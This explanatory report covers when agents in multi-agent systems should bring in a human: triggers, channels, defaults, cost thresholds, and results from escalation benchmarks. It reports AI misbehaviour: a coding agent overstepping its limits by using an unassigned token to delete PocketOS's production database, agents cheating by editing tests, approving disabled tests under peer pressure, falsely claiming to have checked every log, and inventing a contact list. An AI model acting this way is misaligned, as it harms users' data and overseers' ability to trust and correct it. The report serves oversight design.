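# When and how AI agents working with other agents should contact a human

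## What a human contact point is and why groups of agents need one

A human contact point is an arrangement that brings a person into work that AI agents otherwise do on their own. It specifies in advance what triggers contact, how the message is sent, who receives it, and what the agents do if nobody replies. Simple examples include the confirmation box that appears before a coding assistant deletes a file and the call that wakes an engineer when an automated system fails at night.

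When one person typed to one chatbot, that person read every reply, so contact points were easy to overlook. Agents now also work in groups, sometimes for days, and most messages in a group go from one agent to another. This practice is still new. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report to the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found from talks with companies that few had deliberately connected their agents, and that the main exception was coding.

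### Agents, subagents and messages

An agent is an AI model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. A coding agent with a bug to fix might read the program, edit a line, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. Reid and colleagues define an agent by this loop, so they don't count a model that answers one prompt and stops. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. A developer can also use the harness to make the agent wait for a person's approval.

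Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the messages or actions of one affect another. Often one of them is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job and delegates the pieces to subagents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a research tool in which a lead agent analyses the user's question, devises a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel. The user can get the finished answer without seeing any of the messages between agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, subagents report back to the session that launched them. Anthropic's documentation also describes an experimental team mode, in which a lead session assigns work to teammates that then message each other directly. Agents can also affect one another without messages, such as when one writes a file that another later reads.

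Agents from different companies need a shared format. Google published one such standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and it reached version 1.0 in March 2026. One agent sends another a task, which passes through named states such as "working" and "completed". The sender learns little else. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that the sender does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

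Two of the A2A states, "input required" and "authorisation required", pause a task and can serve as human contact points, but they don't guarantee that a human is reached. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the standard, the role "user" means the program that sent the task, and that program may be another agent. A question from a paused task can therefore go to an agent without any person knowing about it.

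### The four parts of a contact point

A hypothetical manufacturer runs 40 purchasing agents that request quotes, negotiate prices and delivery dates with suppliers' agents, and place orders. The manufacturer's agents together take 10,000 actions a day, and two human supervisors are responsible for the results. The suppliers' agents belong to other companies, so the supervisors cannot read their instructions or switch them off.

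Suppose a supplier's agent offers steel at a good price, but only under a three-year contract, and the purchasing agents may sign for one year at most. A contact point for this case has four parts. The trigger is the event or condition that starts the contact, here a contract longer than one year. The channel is how the contact reaches a person, perhaps an approval request on a screen. The recipient is the person who gets it, say the supervisor responsible for metals. The default is what the agent does if the supervisor does not answer in time. It might let the offer lapse and keep buying under the existing terms.

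Each part needs a deliberate choice, and software often supplies only some of the parts. A paused A2A task has a trigger but no human recipient until a developer adds one. *Advanced*, a documentation page for the agent-building framework AG2, shows how to do this. When a remote agent needs input, the calling agent's software passes the question to a "hook", a short function that the developer writes. In the page's example, the hook prompts someone at a keyboard and returns the reply. Claude Code comes with a channel, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a single screen that lists every background session and marks the ones that need a person's input, so it helps a supervisor who is looking at it.

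The default is the easiest part to forget because it takes effect only when no one answers. An agent that waits for a reply is still following a default, and the steel offer may expire while it waits. Signing without a reply would be worse, because the contract binds the company for three years.

### Three sources of contact

Contact with a human can start in three ways, and the purchasing department could use all of them. An agent can ask a question or request permission. A monitor, which is a program or model that watches the agents, can raise an alert without waiting for them to ask. A rule or timetable can also require contact, whatever the agents and monitors report. An approval gate is a fixed rule of this kind, under which a certain type of action waits until a person approves it.

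| Source | Trigger | Channel | Recipient | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | A supplier's agent proposes a penalty clause that the instructions do not cover | Question in a work queue | Supervisor for that product | The agent leaves the clause unsigned and continues with other suppliers |
| A monitor raises an alert | Six purchasing agents accept the same new surcharge within an hour | Page to a phone | Supervisor on duty | The ordering software holds further orders with that surcharge |
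| A rule requires a check | Any first order from a new supplier | Approval request | Supervisor for that product | The order waits |

Questions from agents are already common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague request, in 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that it asks in response to difficulty, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

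Monitors are useful because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. They can also compare agents with each other. Each of the six agents in the table may find the surcharge acceptable, and the pattern shows only when all six are viewed together. The drawback of monitors is false alarms, which are alerts about something that needed no human attention. Rules are predictable because they need no judgement at the moment of action, but they catch only what somebody foresaw.

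### Approving every action, or being able to step in

The most literal form of human oversight requires a person to approve every action. Claude Code works this way by default, asking before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users then click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, a form of alert fatigue.

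Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. In Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching and stepping in, and concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". That is plausible, but the interruption figures alone cannot establish it. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, so the rate would probably rise with automatic approval even if people watched no better than before.

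Without step-by-step approval, it is less clear what supervision should involve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they did little real-time monitoring. They revised plans with the agent before it began, seeded solutions that steered it away from pitfalls, and reviewed the work afterwards. The legal analysis *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which people must be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. It also cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks may not always work, since some actions are irreversible.

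Both accounts allow for a person who does not read everything, but they differ over how soon that person must find out what the agents did. If the purchasing supervisor can cancel an order until six in the evening, a summary at five still allows supervision, but by the next morning it is only a record. Developers can also choose how much an agent does between contacts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that they can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a highly capable purchasing agent can still have a low spending limit.

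### What changes when agents mostly exchange messages with each other

A person who chats with a model also monitors it, without meaning to, because they read its replies and notice strange ones. When two agents talk to each other, no person makes this check, and the receiving agent may build on a strange reply.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence of plain text that omits the departure city and fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Requiring the chatbot to fill in a form is about the simplest way to trigger a check with the contractor. If required fields are empty, the booking agent stops, and the question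 goes back through the chatbot to the contractor.

In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. When o3 asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, that agent created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. Those models are old by now, but telling them about the problem was not enough, and the search ended only when a person stepped in to stop it.

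Even if such errors are rare in each handover (a transfer of work or information from one agent to another), at least one becomes likely over a long chain of handovers. If each handover has an independent chance *p* of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error in *n* handovers is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is just under 10% for 10 handovers, about 39% for 50, and about 63% for 100.

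Independence is a strong assumption, because real errors often cluster. In the extreme case, one shared fault might spoil all 50 handovers in 1% of jobs and none in the rest. The average number of errors per job would be the same as before, but 99 jobs in 100 would be free of errors.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted false information in groups of question-answering agents, using three models and six ways of connecting the agents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the false information was in input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent.

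Groups evidently absorb many isolated mistakes, so the chance of a bad final result may be much lower than 39%, which is the chance that something goes wrong along the way. A mistake by an orchestrator is more dangerous because it can enter every subagent's instructions. A study by Barrak, which Reid and colleagues cite, similarly found that in a chain of planner, executor and critic, a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents that keep reusing each other's messages can settle on a shared falsehood that began as one small error.

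A large group of agents can send too many messages for a person to read, although reading them all would catch some of this. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the solution came about 88 hours after the first launch and that the agents sent 2.7 million messages on the problem, or eight or nine a second. At ten seconds a message, a person would need 7,500 hours to read them, nearly four years of full-time work.

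OpenAI's staff instead steered whole groups of agents by moving agents over from other problems and using a separate AI tool to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them on. They didn't need to read most messages to know the result was correct, because a computer proof checker verified the finished proof, whereas no such checker exists for a purchasing contract.

Reading an agent's record is unreliable even at a slower pace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read the long record of an agent operating a computer missed small but important errors, and could trust a result too much when the overall process looked reasonable. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), when the US standards agency NIST launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026, it listed "the practical impossibility of meaningful real-time human oversight"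 for long-running autonomous processes among the changes that agents bring.

The purchasing department is far smaller than OpenAI's effort, but it has the same problem. To check all 10,000 actions a day, each of the two supervisors would have to check 5,000, which leaves less than six seconds per action in an eight-hour day with no breaks. If a proper check takes one minute, together they can check 960 actions a day, less than a tenth of the total. If 1% of actions contain an error, the agents make about 100 errors a day, and supervisors who pick their 960 actions at random will come across about ten of them.

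## Which events should bring in a person

If the two purchasing supervisors picked their 960 actions at random, they would find about ten errors a day. If triggers selected the actions instead, and 5% of those selected were wrong, the same number of checks would find 48. A useful trigger selects actions that are unusually likely to be wrong, or that would be unusually harmful if they were. The more a person's time costs, the more likely or harmful an error must be to justify a check.

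### When a review is worth its cost

Let *e* be the probability that an action is wrong, *W* the cost if a wrong action goes ahead, and *L* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *e* × *W*. A review costs *L* whether or not it finds anything. If the reviewer catches every error, asking is worthwhile when

*e* × *W* > *L*, which is the same as *e* > *L* / *W*.

Suppose a full review of an order costs $10 of a supervisor's time and a wrong order costs $400. The agent should ask when the chance that the order is wrong is above 10/400, or 2.5%. An agent that is 97% sure of an order should therefore ask, and one that is 98% sure should place it.

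In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the same rule in terms of the agent's probability of being correct. An agent should escalate when this probability falls below 1 − *L*/*W*, here 97.5%, and no other threshold has a lower expected loss. Their proof assumes that a correct action causes no loss, that the human's answer is right, and that the agent's probability is accurate. They also show that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the threshold by the same amount. If an agent always overrates its chance of being right by two percentage points, it won't ask until the true error probability passes 4.5%.

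Human reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only a share *d* of them, a review prevents a loss of *d* × *e* × *W*, and the threshold becomes *L*/(*dW*). If they catch half, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 5%.

Irreversibility changes *W*, and the option to undo an error lowers *W* only in proportion to the chance that somebody notices it in time. Suppose a wrong order costs $20 to cancel before six in the evening and $400 after that. If there is an 80% chance that somebody notices before six, the average cost of an error is 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $400 = $96, and the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 10%. If nobody looks before six, the cost stays at $400 and the threshold at 2.5%.

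When an action can't be undone, *W* can be so large that the calculation becomes unusable. If a bad three-year steel contract would cost $100,000, a $10 review is worth its cost at any error probability above 0.01%. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 comparable decisions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is that low, and it will never have that many. The rule also counts one $100,000 loss as equal to 250 wrong orders at $400 each, although a small company might survive the wrong orders but not the bad contract.

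Delay, by contrast, raises the threshold, because waiting adds to the cost of asking. If the supervisor takes three hours to answer and each hour costs $10, the cost of asking rises from $10 to $40, and the threshold for an ordinary order rises from 2.5% to 10%. Often the agent can avoid most of this cost by working on something else while it waits. When it can't, it has to weigh the two effects together. If the steel offer will lapse before anyone answers, costing the manufacturer a $2,000 saving, asking costs $2,010 and is still worthwhile above an error probability of about 2%.

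### Actions that should wait for a person

Nobody will work out *e* and *W* for 10,000 actions a day, so triggers serve as shortcuts for cases where one of the two is predictably high.

Irreversible actions are the clearest case, since no later check can repair them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide agent rules, gives the examples of permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, requires approval for deletions in development and testing and blocks agents from making them in the live system.

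The weakness of this trigger is that somebody has to know which actions are irreversible. Every email an agent sends is literally irreversible, so designers usually also consider how much damage an action could do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The paper warns that coarse categories delay safe actions, while fine ones are a burden to maintain.

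A spending limit is easier to apply because software can read the amount. The cost rule also suggests where to set it. If 1% of orders are wrong and a wrong order loses half its value, the expected loss is 0.5% of the order, so a $10 review pays for itself above $2,000. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that handle money, notes that loose limits permit large unauthorised payments and tight ones obstruct legitimate work. A limit on single orders also doesn't restrict their total, so forty agents could each place a $1,900 order and spend $76,000 without asking anyone. A limit on the whole department's running total would catch this.

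New permissions and credentials should bring in a person because they increase the harm that every later action could do. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets agents edit files in the user's project folders freely but always asks the user before they write elsewhere in the home directory. Otherwise an agent could change its own permissions by editing its configuration. But this kind of check responds only to requests, so it would miss an agent that finds a working password in a file and uses it. Any use of a credential that nobody assigned to the task should therefore bring in a person too.

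Contact with outsiders can disclose information or commit the company to something, and nobody can take back a message once the other side has read it. But if half of the purchasing agents' 10,000 actions are messages to suppliers, requiring approval for all outside contact would produce 5,000 requests for supervisors who can check 960. A narrower rule might require approval only for the first message to a new company, the acceptance of new terms, and any attachment taken from internal files.

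### Agents that are stuck

When an agent has no permitted way to finish a task, it may look for a forbidden one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag the task for a human and stop. The same option reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. It had little effect on performance on tasks that the agents could solve legitimately.

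Those models are now more than a year old. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested newer ones on seven tasks of the same type and found that the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in every run when the instructions explicitly said the flawed test was off limits. When told to stop if it found a flawed test, it escalated in none of seven runs of the basic version of the task. It left the test alone either way, so the wording affected whether a person heard about the problem. The samples are very small, at most seven runs per condition, but it is easy to write instructions that name the person to tell as well as the point at which to stop.

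An agent should also contact a person when its instructions conflict. If the finance department caps steel purchases for the month and the production manager orders more than the cap, the agent can't settle which of them prevails by working harder. It might decide anyway, perhaps because of a message that appears to give permission. Zhang tested this with a forged authorisation to edit the protected test. GPT-5.6 Sol made the edit in two of seven runs when it had a full set of tools, and never in the other conditions. An agent that receives a surprising permission should confirm it with the person who supposedly gave it.

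Agents can also deadlock, which means each one waits for something that another holds and none can proceed. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which five philosophers share five forks and each needs two to eat. When all five agents moved at once, deadlock occurred in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Three rounds of discussion before each move brought Gemini's rate to zero in 20 runs, while one round hardly helped. A rule about which fork to pick up first also brought the rate to zero.

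This suggests that designers should remove predictable deadlocks before they ask a person to resolve them. The remaining deadlocks are hard to detect because a stuck group can look slow or even busy. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers got two agents to keep replying to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Judged by the number of messages, the pair would have looked busy. A better trigger measures progress, such as the time since any order last moved forward. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a similar trigger, a "circuit breaker" that hands a problem to a human after several failed repairs of the same object or after a change that brings no improvement.

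### Evidence that another agent is misbehaving

If one agent falsifies a result, any work that other agents build on it becomes suspect, and those agents may be the only ones who have read the result. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report such a colleague. A scripted teammate hid or falsified a result and asked the model to go along, and the correct response was to inform the person accountable for the work. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, informed that person in every test.

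Agents did worse when one had to review the work of many. Each teammate submitted some code and a log, and one teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden edit. In 21% of runs with eight teammates and 74% with sixteen, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. They never did this with four or fewer teammates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time. The leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the failures came from incomplete inspection. Software can guard against this fairly easily by comparing an agent's claim to have checked everything with the record of files it opened.

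*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Claude models mentioned a cheating teammate in 87% to 97% of their final reports, but other models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference (31% against 29% across all models). The teammate in Wu and colleagues' tests openly asked the model to take part, which may have made the misconduct harder to ignore. A manufacturer that switches to another model could stop receiving reports of misconduct without noticing. It should also send such reports straight to a supervisor, because the orchestrator may be the agent at fault.

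### Fixed gates and estimates of risk

Some current products use fixed rules to decide when to contact a person, and others use estimates. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's Codex interrupts the user only when an operation would leave its sandbox, a walled-off area where it can work freely. The coding tool Cursor estimates the risk of an action and asks the user if the risk is above a certain level. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate to a person when its confidence drops below a threshold.

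A fixed gate is predictable. The manufacturer can test in advance that it stops an order for $2,001, and it will do so however confident the agent is. But a gate also stops orders that don't need review, which can be expensive. Suppose the agents place 500 orders a day, of which 450 are routine with a 1% chance of error and 50 are unusual with a 10% chance. A review still costs $10 and an error $400, and we assume reviewers catch every error. Reviewing every order costs $5,000 a day. Reviewing none costs $3,800 in errors. Reviewing only the unusual ones costs $2,300, made up of $500 for reviews and $1,800 for errors in routine orders.

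That saving requires a way to recognise the unusual orders. If the estimate misses half of them, the daily cost is $3,050, which is still lower than the cost of reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. Even quite poor estimates can therefore be useful for small, frequent errors, but they are much less suitable for rare disasters. The imperfect estimate saves $750 a day compared with no review, so a single missed contract error of $100,000 would cancel 133 days of savings.

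Some coding agents now replace the human approver with a second model. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) points out that this works only as well as the second model can tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Social pressure can also affect the approving agent. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when at least four teammates backed the request. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved it. When a check exists to bring in a person, another agent's approval should not replace that person's.

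Fixed gates and estimates can work side by side. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that run on their own until they meet an irreversible operation, sensitive data or low confidence. A sensible division is to put gates on actions whose worst outcome is very costly and use estimates for the rest. For the purchasing department, that might lead to these rules:

| Trigger | Possible rule | What detects it |
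|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Hold any contract longer than one year | Ordering software |
| Spending | Hold orders above $2,000, and all orders once the department passes its daily budget | Ordering software |
| New permission or credential | Hold any use of a login not assigned to the task | Access-control software |
| Contact with outsiders | Hold the first message to a new company | Messaging software |
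| Conflicting instructions | Ask who has the final say | The agent |
| Impossible task | Ask when no permitted route remains, or after three failures | The agent or a failure counter |
| Deadlock | Alert if no order moves forward for two hours | A progress timer |
| Misbehaving agent | Report to a supervisor with the evidence | Other agents or a monitor |

### How often to check when nothing has happened

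Some errors set off none of these triggers. An agent might misread a discount table and overpay slightly on every order without coming near any limit. Only a routine check will find this, which leaves open how often to make one.

Suppose a check costs *c* and takes place every *T* hours, so that checking costs *c*/*T* per hour. Errors start at a rate of *r* per hour, and each costs *l* per hour until someone finds it. An error is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 hours. Undetected errors therefore cost *r* × *l* × *T*/2 per hour, and the total hourly cost is

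*c*/*T* + *rlT*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rl*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rl*)).

If a check costs $50, an error occurs once every 200 hours, and each error loses $20 an hour until it is caught, the best interval between checks is √1,000, or about 32 hours, at an average cost of $3.16 an hour. The exact interval matters little, since checking every 24 hours costs $3.28 an hour and every 48 hours costs $3.44, but large departures are expensive. A weekly check would cost about $8.70 an hour. Engineers face much the same trade-off when they decide how often a long computation should save its progress, and the formula for the best interval there has a similar square root.

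The formula assumes that errors start independently and at a steady rate, that each does the same damage every hour, and that a check finds and ends all of them. If a check finds only half, the average error lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval, and the best interval falls to about 18 hours. Weak reviewers therefore make it less worthwhile to ask about a single action but make frequent routine checks more necessary. Errors that spread from agent to agent also call for a shorter interval, because the hourly damage grows until a check finds them.

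The rate *r* should include errors from everything that one check can examine. If each of the 40 agents starts an error every 200 hours, and a single $50 check covers all of them, the best interval between checks is only five hours. Scheduled checks don't help against a loss that is complete within seconds, however short the interval.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The database held live customer data. The founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage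 volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request, and the deletion took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that Crane was watching at his computer as it happened.

Three triggers applied before the data was gone. First, the credential mismatch left the agent stuck, and answering a question at that point would have taken Crane perhaps a minute. Second, nobody had given the agent the token for this job. Crane had created it to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Third, the deletion was irreversible as far as anyone at PocketOS could tell.

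The agent's written rules already prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the real cause was. But if the explanation is accurate, requiring the agent to contact a person when it estimated the risk to be above some threshold would probably also have failed, because the agent misjudged what it was about to delete.

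An approval gate in Cursor or at Railway could have stopped the deletion. The request went out as a typed command, so a Cursor setting that held every command for approval would have caught it. A filter for dangerous commands would have had to recognise a deletion inside a web request, and Crane complains that the guardrails Cursor advertised did not prevent this deletion. A gate at Railway would have been more dependable, because it would have applied to any agent with any token. Crane asks for such a gate, with a confirmation by text message or email that an agent cannot complete by itself.

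The approval request would also have needed to contain the right facts. According to Aquino, the volume had the same name in staging and production, so a question that gave only the name might have misled Crane too. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes that the approver see the agent's reason, the exact command and a preview of its effects, and that the approval cover only that command and then expire. For PocketOS, the preview should have shown that paying customers were using the database.

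Crane wrote that Railway's access tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious. A token that worked only for domains would have blocked the deletion without needing anyone's attention. Crane had at first restored a three-month-old backup, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered the data.

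Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests sent directly by software, like this one, took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48-hour period to those requests. This greatly reduces the harm from an error that somebody notices within two days, although it doesn't bring a person in beforehand. Crane would have noticed in time, since he began to receive texts about failing systems soon after the deletion. People are less likely to intervene while a deletion is under way. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

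## How well AI agents judge when to ask

Some triggers depend on the agent, because often only the agent can notice that its instructions conflict or leave something out. The PocketOS deletion began when an agent got stuck and didn't ask. In tests from early 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often guessed when they should have asked. Newer models do much better, but most of the evidence comes from tests with one agent and a helpful simulated human.

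### Knowing the chance of being wrong

An agent can apply the cost rule only if it knows roughly how likely it is to be wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The models predicted what people had decided: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

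Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this hint to estimate each model's threshold, meaning the accuracy at which it escalated half of its decisions. The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size. When the prompt contained nothing about costs, it was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, but in the Qwen family the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% against 56%.

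In the purchasing department, a review costs $10 and a wrong order costs $400, so an agent should place an order without review only if it is at least 97.5% confident that the order is right. An agent with GPT-5-mini's default threshold would usually place an order that had a 40% chance of being wrong, accepting an expected loss of $160 to save a $10 review.

The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without a hint. The inferred estimate was higher than actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%, while the estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B.

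A good average can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, so no single change to its threshold would correct both errors.

It helped to tell the model that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Letting it reason for longer also helped, but the two changes worked mainly in combination. The table gives the share of decisions in which the model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

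| Model | Neither change | Told the cost | Longer reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning did better still. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in almost every case, even on the film task, which was not in its training. The model had learned to apply the rule but still could not reliably estimate its own chance of error. Each of those prompts stated the accuracy, and when the researchers removed it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score then fell to about 84% and, at the four-to-one cost ratio, to between 48% and 68%.

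A purchasing agent rarely receives such a figure either, but the manufacturer could supply one from its records, such as the share of past orders from new suppliers that turned out wrong. This is probably the study's most useful lesson for a designer. The models it tested are well behind those of December 2026, and nobody seems to have published the same test on newer ones.

### Noticing that something is missing

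An agent can also be wrong because it lacks a fact that only a person knows. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice this, using 300 tasks, half of them programming tasks and half database queries. Each task contains three to five "blockers", pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that prevent a correct solution. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching.

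Agents discover many blockers only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human, with a list of the blockers and their answers. It gives the agent the answer if a question targets a blocker, and replies "irrelevant question" to all other questions, including those that are too broad. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

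The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks five questions. Three are relevant, but two of those concern the same blocker, so the agent resolves only two blockers. Precision, the share of questions that are relevant, is 3/5 = 0.6. Recall, the share of blockers resolved, is 2/4 = 0.5. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that asked 50 questions, with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.08, would score only about 0.15.

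The next table compares the agent's pass rates when it had all the information from the start and when it had to ask. A pass means at least one correct solution in three attempts.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Programming: full information | Programming: had to ask | Programming: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 0.22 | 67% | 2% | 0.33 |
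| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 0.32 | 67% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 0.45 | 85% | 5% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 0.58 | 69% | 9% | 0.30 |

The drop is partly due to the all-or-nothing design, since an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts. But recall is also low. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 23% of blockers, although more than half of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59% but asked 6.6 questions per task, only 36% of which were relevant.

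Scores have risen a lot since then. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0. These look like pass rates, since GPT-5.4 has 9.7 on the leaderboard and passed 9% of all tasks in the paper. The leaderboard and the paper are not exactly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard but had 24% in the paper, so the test set-up may have changed. On the leaderboard alone, the best models now pass about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6.

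A higher pass rate could come from better questions or simply from more of them, and the difference matters to two supervisors with limited time. Other tests from 2026 suggest that agents often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, web tasks in the words of simulated users, who often left out requirements. The agents could ask up to five questions per run but asked 609 in all, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of these concerned something the user had omitted. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for the lost performance.

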